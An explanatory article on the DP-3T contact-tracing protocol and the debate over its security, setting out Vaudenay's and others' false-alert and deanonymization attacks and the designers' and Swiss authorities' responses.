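# Carmela Troncoso and the security critiques of DP-3T by Serge Vaudenay and others

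## How DP-3T works and who disagreed about it

DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing) is a protocol that warns people through their phones if they have spent time near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Carmela Troncoso, who heads the Security and Privacy Engineering Lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, led the international team that published it on 3 April 2020. Five days later Serge Vaudenay, a cryptographer at the same university, published a set of attacks on it. The argument that followed was about whether people could abuse the protocol to set off false warnings or find out who was ill, and whether it was more open to such abuse than the alternative, in which a central server works out who was exposed. In June, Martin Vuagnoux of base23 in Geneva joined Vaudenay in an analysis of SwissCovid, the Swiss app based on the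 design.

Neither side doubted that a tool of this kind was needed. In *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) start from the limits of human contact tracing. Interviews take time and trained staff, and patients cannot name strangers they sat next to on the bus. They also wanted a tool that governments could not later use for other purposes. In an article for BioAlps, a life-sciences network in western Switzerland, Troncoso described an app that "cannot be used for anything other than contact tracing".

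### The low-cost design

The first version of the protocol, which the team later named the low-cost design, rests on one secret per phone. On day *t* the phone holds a 32-byte daily key, SK_t. The next day it replaces that key with a hash of it:

$$SK_t = H(SK_{t-1})$$

H is a cryptographic hash function, easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. Someone who has Tuesday's key can therefore compute Wednesday's and Thursday's, but not Monday's. From the daily key the phone makes its whole stock of ephemeral identifiers (EphIDs) for the day. These are the random-looking numbers that it broadcasts over Bluetooth:

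$$EphID_1 \,||\, \dots \,||\, EphID_n = PRG(PRF(SK_t, \text{"broadcast key"}))$$

The inner function, a pseudorandom function such as HMAC-SHA256, combines the key with a fixed public phrase. The outer function, a pseudorandom generator, expands the result into a long string, which the phone cuts into 16-byte identifiers. The phone broadcasts each identifier for a fixed time, called an epoch. With 15-minute epochs, it needs 96 identifiers a day, so *n* is 96. The phone uses them in random order so that someone who later obtains the key cannot tell which identifier it used at which hour.

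Suppose Anna and Ben, who don't know each other, sit close together on a train on Tuesday from 8:05 to 8:35. The half hour overlaps three epochs, so Ben's phone receives three different identifiers from Anna's. It stores each one with the date and the signal attenuation (how much the signal weakened on the way, a rough measure of distance). It keeps the exact time only until its next download from the server. Anna's phone does the same with Ben's identifiers. At this stage, nothing on Ben's phone shows that the three identifiers came from one person who sat there for half an hour. The phone deletes them after 14 days.

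Anna develops symptoms on Thursday and tests positive on Friday. People become contagious one to three days before symptoms, so the health authority treats her as contagious from Tuesday and authorizes her upload. With her consent, her phone sends the server Tuesday's key and the date. It then deletes the key and picks a new random one, because otherwise anyone could use the published key to compute her later identifiers. Phones running the app also occasionally send dummy uploads so that an eavesdropper on the network can't pick out the real patients. The server adds Anna's key to a public list without doing any computation on it.

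Ben's phone downloads the list. It hashes Tuesday's key repeatedly to get the keys for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, regenerates 96 identifiers for each of the four days, and looks for them in its own records from those dates. Three of the 384 identifiers match, all on Tuesday. A match counts only if the phone received the identifier before the server published the key. The phone combines the measurements into an exposure score and compares it with a threshold set by the health authority. The Swiss criterion was fifteen minutes at less than 1.5 metres. Ben's score reaches the threshold, so he gets a warning. Anna's upload contained nothing about him, and no record of the meeting has left his phone.

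The public list is the weak point for privacy because anyone can download it, including someone who has written software to record exactly when, where and from whom each identifier came. The broadcasts have a separate weakness because Ben's phone stores any well-formed number it receives and cannot check which phone sent it. Most of Vaudenay's attacks start from one of these two weaknesses.

### Two costlier versions

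The team's unlinkable design has no daily key. For every epoch *i* the phone draws a new random seed and broadcasts the first 128 bits of its hash:

$$EphID_i = LEFTMOST128(H(seed_i))$$

The receiving phone stores H(EphID_i || i), a hash of the identifier together with the epoch number, so an identifier copied and rebroadcast in a later epoch matches nothing. After a positive test, the patient can choose which epochs to report and leave out, say, Monday morning. The server publishes the hashed identifiers in a Cuckoo filter instead of publishing the seeds. This compact data structure lets a phone check whether an entry is present without getting a readable list of all the entries. The filter occasionally gives a false match, and the team set it to produce one per million users over five years. If Anna had used this version, nothing the server published would have linked her three identifiers.

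In the hybrid design, the phone generates one 16-byte seed per time window and derives the identifiers for that window much as in the low-cost design. The team recommended windows of two or four hours. A patient can again leave out some windows, and the phone leaves out any in which it detected no other phone at close range.

The extra privacy costs bandwidth, since every phone has to download the data of every new patient. For a contagious period of five days and 15-minute epochs, Troncoso and colleagues give these figures per diagnosed patient:

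- 36 bytes in the low-cost design (the 32-byte key and 2-byte day counter that they describe actually add up to 34)
- 2,880 bytes in the unlinkable design, for 5 × 96 hashed identifiers
- 480 to 960 bytes in the hybrid design, for 30 seeds with four-hour windows or 60 with two-hour windows

At the Swiss peak of 1,390 new cases a day, each user would have downloaded 0.04 MB a day with the low-cost design, 3.82 MB with the unlinkable design and 0.64 MB with the hybrid design using four-hour windows. At Spain's peak of 9,181 cases a day, the unlinkable design would have required every user in the country to download about 25 MB a day. The team therefore had good reason to keep the low-cost design as an option, although it knew that this design gave patients the least protection.

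### Phones or a server

In a centralized system, a patient's phone uploads the identifiers it has received, whereas in DP-3T it uploads the key to those it has sent. ROBERT, designed by the French institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, is a centralized system. Each phone registers with a server, which gives it a permanent pseudonym and ephemeral identifiers derived from that pseudonym. Only the server holds the secret needed to turn an identifier back into a pseudonym. If Anna and Ben had used ROBERT, Anna's phone would have uploaded Ben's identifiers, the server would have recovered his pseudonym and raised his exposure score, and Ben's phone would have learned the result at its next routine query. The DP-3T team feared that anyone who held the secret, whether the operator, the police or an intruder, could link all of Ben's broadcasts to one pseudonym and track him through past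 and future recordings of them. The uploads would also let the server work out who had met whom, and such contact graphs are easy to match to real names. ROBERT's designers proposed sending the uploads through an anonymous channel, but the DP-3T team judged this ineffective.

Both kinds of design had developed under the Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing project (PEPP-PT), which went public on 1 April. The Register's *Contact-tracing or contact sport?* (2020) reports that Marcel Salathé, a DP-3T member at EPFL, left on 17 April because he found PEPP-PT neither open nor transparent enough, and that the German research centre CISPA followed a day later. The DP-3T project page records that the project's partners resigned from PEPP-PT.

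Vaudenay's view of the choice between centralized and decentralized systems shifted over these weeks. In his April report, *Analysis of DP3T* (2020), he concluded that decentralization "creates more privacy threats than it solves", though he later acknowledged that nobody had yet documented a centralized system to compare it with. ROBERT's specification came out on 18 April, and on 6 May Vaudenay gave a more even verdict in *Centralized or Decentralized?* (2020). He concluded that a centralized system puts all its users' anonymity at risk, above all from a malicious authority, while a decentralized one puts the anonymity of people who report a diagnosis at risk from anyone.

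Vaudenay compared centralized and decentralized systems risk by risk. A leak of a centralized server's secret would be disastrous, but the secret is very hard to get. In a decentralized system, published daily keys also let an attacker link identifiers, without a break-in, but only those of users who reported. He gave decentralized systems "a clear advantage" on the risk of tracking people, but centralized systems did better if a phone was seized. A DP-3T phone can reconstruct its own broadcasts from about the past two weeks, while a ROBERT phone erases each identifier after its last use. An employer or a jealous spouse who forces someone to hand over a phone can therefore prove more with a DP-3T phone. He also argued that a user who cares about privacy above everything might install a decentralized app and then refuse to report, because reporting would expose them. He offered no data for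 this argument about incentives.

Vaudenay held that these comparisons together don't produce a ranking and that any overall preference is subjective. That seems right, since how a reader weighs the risk from a health ministry with a database against the risk from a neighbour with an antenna depends a good deal on the ministry and the neighbour. But it also means that his own comparison gives no reason to prefer ROBERT. He objected more strongly to how DP-3T's supporters presented the matter. More than 300 scientists had signed a joint statement that named DP-3T among four "privacy-preserving" decentralized projects, and Vaudenay thought the published attacks already showed that description to be false.

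### What Apple and Google built

Google and Apple narrowed the choice on 10 April, when they announced what became Google and Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN), phone software that handles the keys, broadcasts and matching for decentralized apps. SwissCovid ran on it. App makers could hardly bypass the two companies. Troncoso (2021) explained in *Privacy by Design from Theory to Practice in the Context of COVID-19* that an app needed Apple's cooperation to run in the background on an iPhone, and both companies' cooperation to save battery and to work between iPhones and Android phones.

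GAEN follows the low-cost design closely, except that the phone draws a fresh random key each day instead of hashing the previous one. Anna's phone would upload a separate key for each contagious day, and she could withhold one of them. Nobody could compute Wednesday's key from Tuesday's, though an attacker with enough other information might still work out that both were hers. Each published key still links all the identifiers of its day. Troncoso and colleagues therefore classed GAEN as their hybrid design with the window stretched to a full day, and noted that this improves less on the low-cost design than a shorter window would. They wanted a window of two to four hours, and DP-3T publicly urged both companies to adopt its later privacy improvements. Much of what Vaudenay had written about the April protocol therefore still applied to the app that the Swiss installed in June.

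### The order of the documents

The two sides revised and published so quickly that it is easy to compare a criticism with the wrong version. All dates are in 2020.

- 3 April: the DP-3T team publishes its white paper, with the low-cost design only.
- 7 April: a revision adds the unlinkable design, and its security analysis now includes a replay attack (recording someone's identifier and broadcasting it later) on the low-cost one.
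- 8 April: Vaudenay publishes his analysis, whose only reference is the version of 3 April.
- 6 May: Vaudenay publishes his comparison of centralized and decentralized systems.
- By 25 May: the DP-3T team publishes a separate risk evaluation covering both kinds of system.
- 25 May: the final white paper appears, with the hybrid design added.
- 5 June: Vaudenay and Vuagnoux submit *Analysis of SwissCovid* (2020) to the public security test of the app. It becomes public on 16 June.

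The revision of 7 April thus preceded Vaudenay's report by a day. When he published his replay attack on the low-cost design, the team had already described one and offered a second design. The team may still have learned of the problem from him. According to *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* (2020), a repost of Vaudenay's own web page, he wrote the report for the designers alone and they suggested making it public. They had evidently read it before 8 April, and perhaps before they finished their revision. In the white paper's changelog, the team credits several changes to numbered comments from outside readers but gives no origin for the replay attack. Vaudenay noted that the version of 3 April already listed "fake contact events" among the possible threats. It is probably impossible to establish who saw the attack first, and this matters less than the fact that both sides had it in print within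 a week of the protocol's release. They went on to dispute how much harm it could do.

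## False alerts: replay, relay and forged contacts

DP-3T's broadcasts carry no signature, so any device that has received one of a user's identifiers can rebroadcast it, and phones within range will record a contact with that user. If the user later reports a positive test, the owners of those phones may get a warning about someone they have never been near.

Vaudenay imagined rivals for a job or a sports title using false alerts to keep each other from competing. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux added that people might inject an alert into their own phones to get paid time off.

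### Vaudenay's five cases

A false alert requires the victim's phone first to receive an identifier and later to receive the key behind it as a patient's key. The five cases in Vaudenay's April report differ mainly in how the attacker achieves the second step.

The crudest way to cause a false alert is to invent a key, broadcast an identifier made from it near the victim, and then impersonate the server to send the key to the victim's phone. This works only if the phone doesn't check which server it is connected to, so an ordinary authenticated connection prevents it.

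An attacker who can't impersonate the server can try to get the invented key onto the real list with a false report. Whether this works depends on how the health authority authorizes uploads. Vaudenay proposed a human check, such as a medical diagnosis. The only technical substitute he saw was to run the app on a trusted platform module, protected hardware that can verify the software, but he thought this imperfect.

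SwissCovid relied on the human check. A patient received a single-use 12-digit code that was valid for 24 hours. *Lessons from SwissCovid* (Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, 2020) described two bugs, both fixed by then, that had weakened this protection. The authorities had uploaded dummy keys with future dates, which an attacker could have broadcast on those dates, and a flaw in the server's check let people report keys without any authorization. A patient could also sell the code. The DP-3T team had proposed a stricter procedure, described in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (Morio, Esiyok and colleagues, 2022). The phone commits to its keys before the test, and the code later works only for those keys, so a buyer would have to bribe people before they knew their results.

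In Vaudenay's third case, the attacker takes a real patient's key from the public list and broadcasts identifiers made from it, so no false report is needed. The attack works only if the key is still valid that day and the victim's phone accepts identifiers from a key that is already public. Vaudenay's remedy was to treat a key as expired once it is published, although phones that haven't yet downloaded the key can still be fooled. The final DP-3T white paper has a rule of this kind, but not every app enforced one. *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals* (Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, 2022) reported that the attack worked well in Italy and Austria, while SwissCovid seemed to filter out such keys.

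The fourth case is the replay attack, which uses identifiers from people who have not yet reported anything and works only if one of them later tests positive. This is more likely if the identifiers are collected near a hospital. Vaudenay also described a black market in which collectors would be paid only for identifiers that turned out to belong to patients. He conceded that this seemed unrealistic at first, but thought automated contracts could make it work.

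The fifth case is a relay attack. An accomplice stands near a likely patient and forwards the signals from that person's phone to the attacker, who broadcasts them beside the victim while they are still current. Vaudenay considered this harder than replay but still cheap. It is the hardest case to prevent, since the forwarded signals are genuine and arrive on time.

### Making the sender answer

Vaudenay first suggested countering replay by adding a short tag to each broadcast, computed from the daily key, the identifier and the approximate time. The receiving phone stores the tag with its own record of the time and checks it once the key is public. The check detects identifiers replayed in a later period, but not those replayed within the same period.

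To close that gap he proposed a challenge-and-response protocol. Anna's phone derives a second secret, EphSK_i, for each identifier. When Ben's phone hears the identifier, it sends back a random number, the challenge, and Anna's phone answers with

$$tag_i = MAC(EphSK_i, \langle Challenge_i, t_i \rangle)$$

MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with the secret can compute, and *t_i* is the approximate time. Ben's phone stores the identifier, the challenge and the tag. If Anna reports, his phone uses the published key to recompute the secret and check the tag. An attacker with only a recording of Anna's identifier cannot compute the tag for a new challenge.

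The computation is trivial, but with challenges Anna's phone can no longer send one message to everyone nearby, as it does in DP-3T. It has to hold a separate exchange with each phone, so in a railway carriage with 50 users it would answer 49 challenges for each new identifier. The stored answers are also evidence that two people met, and Vaudenay suggested keeping the tags short to weaken that evidence.

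The exchange also does not stop a live relay, because the attacker can forward both the challenge and the answer. The direct defence is a distance-bounding protocol, which limits how far away the other device can be by timing its replies. Vaudenay judged this hard to implement and used location instead. In his extended version, Ben's phone sends its location, and Anna's phone answers only if it is nearby. The two phones choose the challenge jointly, and the tag covers no other part of their exchange, so Ben cannot use it to prove where Anna was. The protection works only if both phones use their true locations.

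Krzysztof Pietrzak, a cryptographer at IST Austria, found a way to avoid the two-way exchange between phones. In *Delayed Authentication* (2020), Anna's phone picks a random number and uses it to create a cryptographic commitment to the current time and, if available, the location. It computes a tag over the commitment with its secret key and broadcasts only the random number and the tag. Ben's phone rebuilds the commitment from its own time and location, stores it with the tag and deletes the random number. When Anna's key is published, the tag matches only if both phones had the same time and place. The stored data doesn't reveal when or where they met, an advantage over Vaudenay's simple tag. But blocking a relay still requires location data, which the DP-3T team had set out not to collect.

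### The DP-3T team's answer

Troncoso and colleagues answered the replay attack by shortening the time in which a stolen identifier can be used. Suppose an attacker records one from Anna's phone at 8:10 a.m. In the low-cost design, it is usable for the rest of the day. In the hybrid design, it expires at the end of its time window, which would be noon if the window runs from eight to twelve. In the unlinkable design, it expires at the end of its epoch, which might be 8:15 with 15-minute epochs. In this example, only the low-cost design would let an attacker record identifiers at a hospital in the morning and replay them at an office after lunch.

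It does little against someone who sends them over the internet in seconds. The white paper calls such a relay "unavoidable" in systems based on passive Bluetooth broadcasts. It also concedes that in any practical Bluetooth system, an attacker with a powerful transmitter can appear close to many people at once, and can turn those contacts into alerts by testing positive or bribing a patient. Vaudenay had reached much the same conclusion about the technical limits in April, when he wrote that replay within the same period would always be possible without interaction.

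The team countered that most centralized systems are worse. Under ROBERT, a technically skilled patient can add a target's identifiers to the list before uploading it, and the server will count a meeting that never took place. The patient needs no transmitter and can pick the victims after getting the test result. The white paper exempts only DESIRE, a later design in which both phones must take part in an exchange.

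This is a fair point about attackers who have a positive test or can buy one, since in DP-3T they would have had to broadcast to the victims beforehand. It is a weaker reply to Vaudenay's replay case, where the attacker is healthy and uses strangers' identifiers. Under ROBERT, a similar attacker would broadcast the victim's identifiers outside a hospital so that patients' phones collect and upload them. But to reach a crowd this way, the attacker has to capture an identifier from each person in it. With DP-3T, one future patient's identifier, broadcast in a railway station, can reach everyone there.

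The best support for the counterclaim is a formal analysis that Morio and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They modelled France's ROBERT app, Germany's GAEN-based Corona-Warn-App and the original DP-3T specification in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within the model. Their models allow any number of users and an adversary who can decide where people go and take over phones, servers or health authorities. They found 27 attack patterns, some common to all three systems and others dependent on how each system authorized uploads.

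The largest difference was that ROBERT was more exposed to mass false alerts when the attacker controlled an infected user's phone. Morio and colleagues concluded that this held for both opportunistic and well-funded attackers. Linking national systems also made each of them vulnerable to a corrupted health authority abroad, with worse effects in centralized systems. Dennis Jackson, one of the paper's four authors, had been a member of the DP-3T team, but the machine-checked models leave less room for partiality than an informal comparison would. The analysis establishes which attacks are possible and under what conditions, but not how likely they are.

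### Two hours, and a number anyone could alter

SwissCovid inherited its replay protection from GAEN. Each GAEN identifier belongs to a ten-minute slot, and the receiving phone checks that it arrived within two hours of that slot. This tolerance is much stricter than the low-cost design's full day but much looser than a 15-minute epoch. Dehaye and Reardon (2020), in *SwissCovid*, saw the tolerance as a compromise with privacy, because a stricter check would require phones to keep an exact log of encounters for two weeks, which anyone who seized a phone might read.

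Vaudenay and Vuagnoux's June report also described a weakness that was new to the DP-3T researchers, as the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health acknowledged. Along with each identifier, a phone sends a few encrypted bytes that state its transmission power. The receiving phone can decrypt them only after the sender's key is published. It then computes the attenuation:

$$attenuation = declared\ power - received\ power$$

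SwissCovid counted contact time in full when attenuation was below 55 dB, at half between 55 and 63 dB, and not at all above 63 dB. In an invented example, Anna's phone declares a power of −20 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), and a phone across a large hall receives the signal at −90 dBm. The attenuation is −20 − (−90) = 70 dB, so the contact is ignored. If an attacker repeats Anna's message with the declared power changed to −40 dBm, and the phone again receives it at −90 dBm, the attenuation is 50 dB and the contact counts in full. GAEN scanned every three to five minutes and credited at most five minutes per scan, so about four of these readings would reach the 15 minutes needed for a warning.

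The encryption doesn't prevent this because it hides the number without authenticating it. Changing the encrypted bits changes the corresponding bits of the decrypted value, and the phone can't detect the change. However, the attacker can't read the original value, so some attempts will make the contact look more distant.

Google saw little point in a fix. In a September 2020 reply, which appears in Packet Storm's security advisory *GAEN Protocol Metadata Deanonymization and Risk-score Inflation Issues*, it argued that an attacker with a strong antenna can look close without altering anything. It added that some Android phones transmit up to 30 dB more weakly than others, so the system has to tolerate large differences anyway. That is a good answer for attackers with special equipment, but Dehaye and Reardon were concerned with an attacker who controls many ordinary phones, which can't transmit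 at high power but can misstate the power they use. For that case, Google relied on app-store rules and restrictions in the operating system.

### The Swiss assessment

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which ran the public security test of SwissCovid, repeated in *Replay Attacks* (14 June 2020) its earlier finding that replay was "the only real sabotage possibility" it could find in the protocol. Its example was an attacker who records identifiers near a hospital or test centre and broadcasts them at high power in a train station.

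The agency nevertheless judged the app's benefit greater than the risk. It considered such attacks expensive. People who received a warning were entitled to a free test, so a targeted victim would soon be cleared, and a mass attack would show up as a surge in tests. In the worst case the authorities could switch the app off, losing the money spent on development and an opportunity, though that might be what an attacker trying to discredit the app wanted.

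The NCSC also wrote that a centralized app would be vulnerable to replay "to a certain, though lower, degree". This doesn't contradict the DP-3T team's counterclaim, which was about patients who tamper with their uploads. The agency had suggested mixing a coarse location code into the identifiers so that they would match only for people in the same area, but the proposal was turned down because the app would have needed access to location information.

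In its point-by-point reply to Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, *Security Issue Submission*, the agency called the replay risk "known and documented". On 17 June the two annotated a copy in red, objecting that the document the agency cited gave an attack window of one epoch, whereas they had said one epoch plus two hours on average. GAEN's tolerance supports their figure. The difference matters in the agency's own example, because two hours is enough to get from the hospital to a station in another city, while ten minutes is barely enough to leave the hospital.

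### What the experiments showed

By then a German group had built a working relay, described in *Mind the GAP* (Baumgärtner, Dmitrienko and colleagues, 2020). The group placed inexpensive Raspberry Pi computers in Marburg, Gießen and Darmstadt and connected them through a central server. Each one picked up the Bluetooth messages around it and rebroadcast those from the other sites. The group gave a phone in Marburg a recognizable identifier, "mr42", and found it in the log of an iPhone in Gießen. The relay created false contacts between phones 40 kilometres apart without any action by the users.

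Only teams approved by health authorities could use GAEN at the time, so Baumgärtner and colleagues ran the test on DP-3T's earlier sample app. They showed that a phone accepted the distant identifier, but they did not continue the test to the point of producing an exposure warning. Forwarding took seconds and an identifier lasted ten minutes, so GAEN's time check probably would not have stopped the relay. The cheap hardware also weakens the NCSC's cost argument, although an attacker would still need someone who would later test positive at one end and enough time near the victims at the other.

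The Federal Office of Public Health had also said that attackers would need devices in Switzerland, near both the patients and the victims, and might face prosecution there. Dehaye and Reardon replied that the devices could be the phones of unsuspecting residents. Many free apps contain code from advertising companies, which gets the same permissions as the app. Of 1,550 randomly selected Android apps, 63 had the Bluetooth and precise-location permissions that a relay would need.

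Dehaye and Reardon examined one of the 63, a spirit-level app with more than ten million installations. They exposed a test phone to four fake Bluetooth signals, including one in GAEN's format, and recorded what the app sent out. It sent outside companies the hardware addresses of all four, the phone's exact location, and the content of one signal. It did not send the GAEN identifier or rebroadcast anything, and Dehaye and Reardon did not accuse anyone of planning to. They showed that millions of phones were already running the collecting half of a relay, and argued that the rest would take little extra code. Apple had already begun hiding exposure signals from other apps on iPhones, so the danger was mainly to Android phones.

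All these attacks depend on guessing who will fall ill. *On the Effectiveness of Time Travel to Inject COVID-19 Alerts*, presented by Iovino, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux in 2021, describes an attack that avoids the guesswork by changing the clock on the victim's phone. An attacker can set the clock back a few days from outside the phone. The phone then accepts identifiers made from a key already on the public list, as if it had received them before the key was published. Once the clock is right again, the phone downloads the key, finds the match and warns its owner. The attack worked on several phones with SwissCovid and the Italian app Immuni, and the researchers confirmed it on the English, German and Belgian apps. In a talk on the work, they said the attack takes 20 seconds.

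This attack reuses published keys, as in Vaudenay's third case. The remedy he had proposed for that case fails here because a phone with the wrong date cannot detect that a key has expired. His challenge-and-response protocol would not help either, because anyone with the published key can derive the secret behind each identifier and answer any challenge correctly. A defence would first have to prevent outsiders from changing the phone's clock.

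## Identifying people who report an infection

The key that Anna reports doesn't include her name. But someone who recorded even one of her phone's broadcasts, and knows it came from her, can match it to the key and learn that she was infected. In May, Vaudenay wrote that this was probably the main vulnerability of decentralized systems. The attacker downloads the same list that every phone downloads and transmits nothing, so neither Anna nor the health authority will notice.

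### From a good memory to a network of receivers

The attacks in Vaudenay's April report differ mainly in how someone finds out whose phone sent an identifier. In the simplest case, which requires no planning, a user receives a warning, gets worried and uses a tool to read the identifiers stored on his phone. He sees that the matching identifiers all arrived during the same part of Tuesday, and he remembers the woman who sat opposite him on the train. The final design made this harder, because the phone soon discards the exact time each identifier arrived. GAEN doesn't show users the identifiers their phones have received.

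In the "paparazzi" attack, a photographer with a good antenna records a celebrity's phone from across the street, then checks the public list every day for a match to sell to a newspaper. A single recorded identifier is enough for a match. The "nerd" attack has no chosen target. Someone writes an app that follows the same protocol but also stores the time, the place and whatever its user types in about the people nearby, such as their gender, approximate age or bus line. Such a database may include many people who later become patients. A "militia" pools its members' databases, and Vaudenay warned that it might threaten sick people and force them into isolation.

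In May he added that organizations that already know their visitors' names can also identify people who report an infection. A hotel can put a Bluetooth receiver at the check-in desk, a shop at the till where customers show their discount cards, and a company at its entrance. An ordinary app can do something similar if it can read the phone owner's calendar, which shows whom the owner is meeting. *Proximity Tracing in an Ecosystem of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) also describes a risk to people who never installed a tracing app. If other software on their phones records the identifiers around them, whoever controls that software can compare those identifiers with the public list and learn that the phone's owner was exposed.

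Vaudenay also considered how an attacker could discover private meetings. Suppose Ben's employer suspects him of meeting Anna, who works for a competitor. If the employer can tell that Anna has reported, and Ben looks alarmed as soon as her key is published, the two probably met. In an active version, the attacker sends Anna false alerts until she reports. This assumes that an alert can lead to a report, and where the authority demands a positive test, Anna would also have to be infected. The passive version works wherever people react visibly to a warning. Vaudenay later accepted that this risk exists in all contact tracing systems, but he thought it worse in decentralized ones because patients are easier to identify.

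Ben could also collect evidence that he met Anna. *Towards Defeating Mass Surveillance and SARS-CoV-2* (Avitabile, Botta and colleagues, 2021) described how he could put a time-stamped commitment to her identifier on a blockchain before she reports. Once her key is public, he can open the commitment and prove that he had the identifier beforehand. Vaudenay, who had cited the paper as a preprint in May 2020, imagined people using such proofs for blackmail or lawsuits. The proof doesn't establish for certain that Ben met Anna, since someone else could have recorded the identifier and passed it to him.

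An attacker who can coerce a user does not need to record anything in advance, because the user's app has already done so. Someone who forced Ben to hand over his phone could see which countries he had visited in the past 14 days, how many phones had been near his and, with a militia's database, perhaps whose they were. An employer could also recalculate Ben's exposure with a lower threshold and send him home even though his app had shown no warning. In May Vaudenay added that if a sensor picks up an identifier during a burglary, police have two weeks to search suspects' phones for the key that generated it.

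### What any warning gives away

The DP-3T team summarized its separate risk evaluation in the final white paper. It considered attackers ranging from a regular user, who sees only what the app displays, to intelligence agencies and organizations with unlimited budgets. A regular user learns only that she was exposed at some point. The dispute with Vaudenay was mostly about the "tech-savvy" user, who can modify the app and set up antennas.

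Troncoso and colleagues held that such a user can identify patients in any tracing system, because she needs only a warning from it, which every such system must issue. She registers many accounts, uses each for one short period and keeps a diary of the people she meets. With 32 accounts, for example, she could cover the working day from 8:00 to 16:00 in quarter-hours. If the ninth account, used only from 10:00 to 10:15, later receives a warning, the patient is someone she met in those fifteen minutes. If her diary lists only one person for that time, she knows who the patient is.

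The team accepted that its designs make this easier. An attacker needs only one modified phone instead of multiple accounts, because the attacker can check each recorded identifier against the public list. But the team thought few people were at risk. Close contacts, such as family, friends and colleagues, would tell the attacker about their diagnosis themselves. Anonymous people would stay anonymous unless the attacker paid for a system such as surveillance cameras with face recognition. That left "routine-sharing" people, such as a supermarket cashier or a fellow passenger on the daily bus. Identifying them without permission would probably violate data protection law and perhaps computer misuse law, which makes the attack riskier for the attacker.

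These groups have exceptions. People do not always tell their colleagues that they are ill. The team evidently knew this, since one reason it gave for letting patients leave out certain periods was that people in small communities might not want others to learn of a diagnosis through the app. Vaudenay's hotel can also identify a stranger without a camera, because guests give their names at the desk.

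Bengio, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Inherent privacy limitations of decentralized automatic contact tracing system*, agreed that technology cannot remove some of the privacy risks and that legal or economic remedies may be needed. But their letter is about decentralized systems, so it is weak evidence for the claim that centralized ones are just as exposed.

The team made that claim in its written response to Vaudenay's April report. Avitabile and colleagues quote the team as calling the paparazzi attack a "known attack vector inherent to all contact tracing systems", and note that it did not deny that his attacks applied to DP-3T. Avitabile and colleagues offered their own system, Pronto-C2, as a counterexample. In Pronto-C2, each broadcast points to a public key on a bulletin board. After Anna and Ben meet, each phone can combine its own secret key with the other's public key to compute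 the same shared secret. If Anna reports, her phone posts a value derived from that secret, which Ben's phone recognizes. A photographer's receiver that only listens has no key, so it cannot recognize anything Anna posts.

With 5,000 new patients a day and a ten-day contagious period, each Pronto-C2 user would download about 177 MB daily. DP-3T's unlinkable design would need less than 30 MB for the same patients. Pronto-C2 also could not run on GAEN, which generates identifiers in its own way.

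The counterexample stops the photographer but not the attacker with many accounts. Avitabile and colleagues conceded that someone who places an active phone at every location, with a new one for each period, will always learn where and when one of them met a patient. But that attacker has to keep a phone close enough to the patient for long enough to set off a warning, while the photographer needs only one message, received from across the street. Contact tracing therefore carries an inherent risk that someone who sat beside Anna for a quarter of an hour may work out that she was ill, but a stranger with an antenna can do so because her keys are published.

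### Two sightings of the same phone

Published keys also let an attacker combine observations. Suppose she records the phones of 30 people she can name at 10:11 and another group of 30 at 14:14, with two people present both times. Later, she learns from the published keys that one identifier from each occasion belongs to a patient.

In the low-cost design, both identifiers come from the same published key, so the same phone broadcast them. The patient must be one of the two people who were there both times.

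In the unlinkable design, the attacker learns that both identifiers belong to patients, but not whether they belong to the same patient. There may be one patient, who is one of the two people she saw twice, or two patients, one among the 28 people she saw only in the morning and one among the 28 she saw only in the afternoon. That makes 2 + 28 × 28 = 786 possible explanations.

These explanations are not equally likely, because one infection is more probable than two. If each of the 58 people independently has a probability *q* of being a patient who reports everything, the probability that both identifiers came from one person is

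$$P = \frac{2(1-q)}{2(1-q) + 784q}$$

This is about 20% when *q* is 1 in 100 and about 72% when *q* is 1 in 1,000. In the second case, the attacker can again be fairly confident that the patient is one of two people. The unlinkable design therefore hides patients much better when many people are infected.

The hybrid design gives the same protection here if the two sightings fall in different time windows. GAEN does not, because its key covers the whole day. If Anna was the only person near the receiver, a single match identifies her in every version, unless she left that period out of her report.

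With enough receivers, linked sightings become a record of someone's movements. Avitabile and colleagues describe a working receiver built by Otto Seiskari, who used it to show that, under the low-cost design, anyone with a large fleet of such devices could track where patients had been in the two weeks before their diagnosis. Vaudenay pointed out that a camera beside each receiver would add a picture to every match. The German group that relayed identifiers between Marburg and Gießen also built Bluetooth sniffers for phones and Raspberry Pis. It demonstrated under real-world conditions that, with GAEN, observers could profile infected people and possibly identify them. GAEN's keys change daily, so each record covers only one day, but an attacker might link the days if, for instance, they all start at the same house.

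### Secret sharing and trusted hardware

To make identifiers harder to collect, Troncoso and colleagues proposed splitting each one into *n* shares and broadcasting them separately. A receiver needs any *k* shares to reconstruct the identifier. Suppose a phone sends 60 shares in five minutes and 30 are enough. A nearby phone that picks up 80% of the broadcasts gets about 48 shares and succeeds. A distant receiver that picks up 20% gets about 12 and fails, as does the phone of a passer-by who is close for only one minute.

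The team calculated that, with suitable settings, a phone within 5 metres would have a more than 99.9% chance of receiving the identifier in five minutes, while an eavesdropper 16 metres away would have less than a 1% chance. These figures assume ordinary equipment, and a better antenna improves the eavesdropper's odds. Vaudenay doubted that a well-equipped photographer would have more trouble receiving the identifier than a genuine app would, and he wanted experiments. Secret sharing also does little to stop a hotel from collecting the identifiers of guests who spend five minutes at the desk, and a high *k* makes phones miss short contacts.

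It was unclear how much splitting identifiers would affect battery life. The white paper states both that the effect should not be significant and that it would be "non-negligible" without changes to components such as Bluetooth chips. Avitabile and colleagues cite another document in which the DP-3T team noted that splitting would wake the phone's processor more often. GAEN did not adopt the idea and sends the whole identifier in every message.

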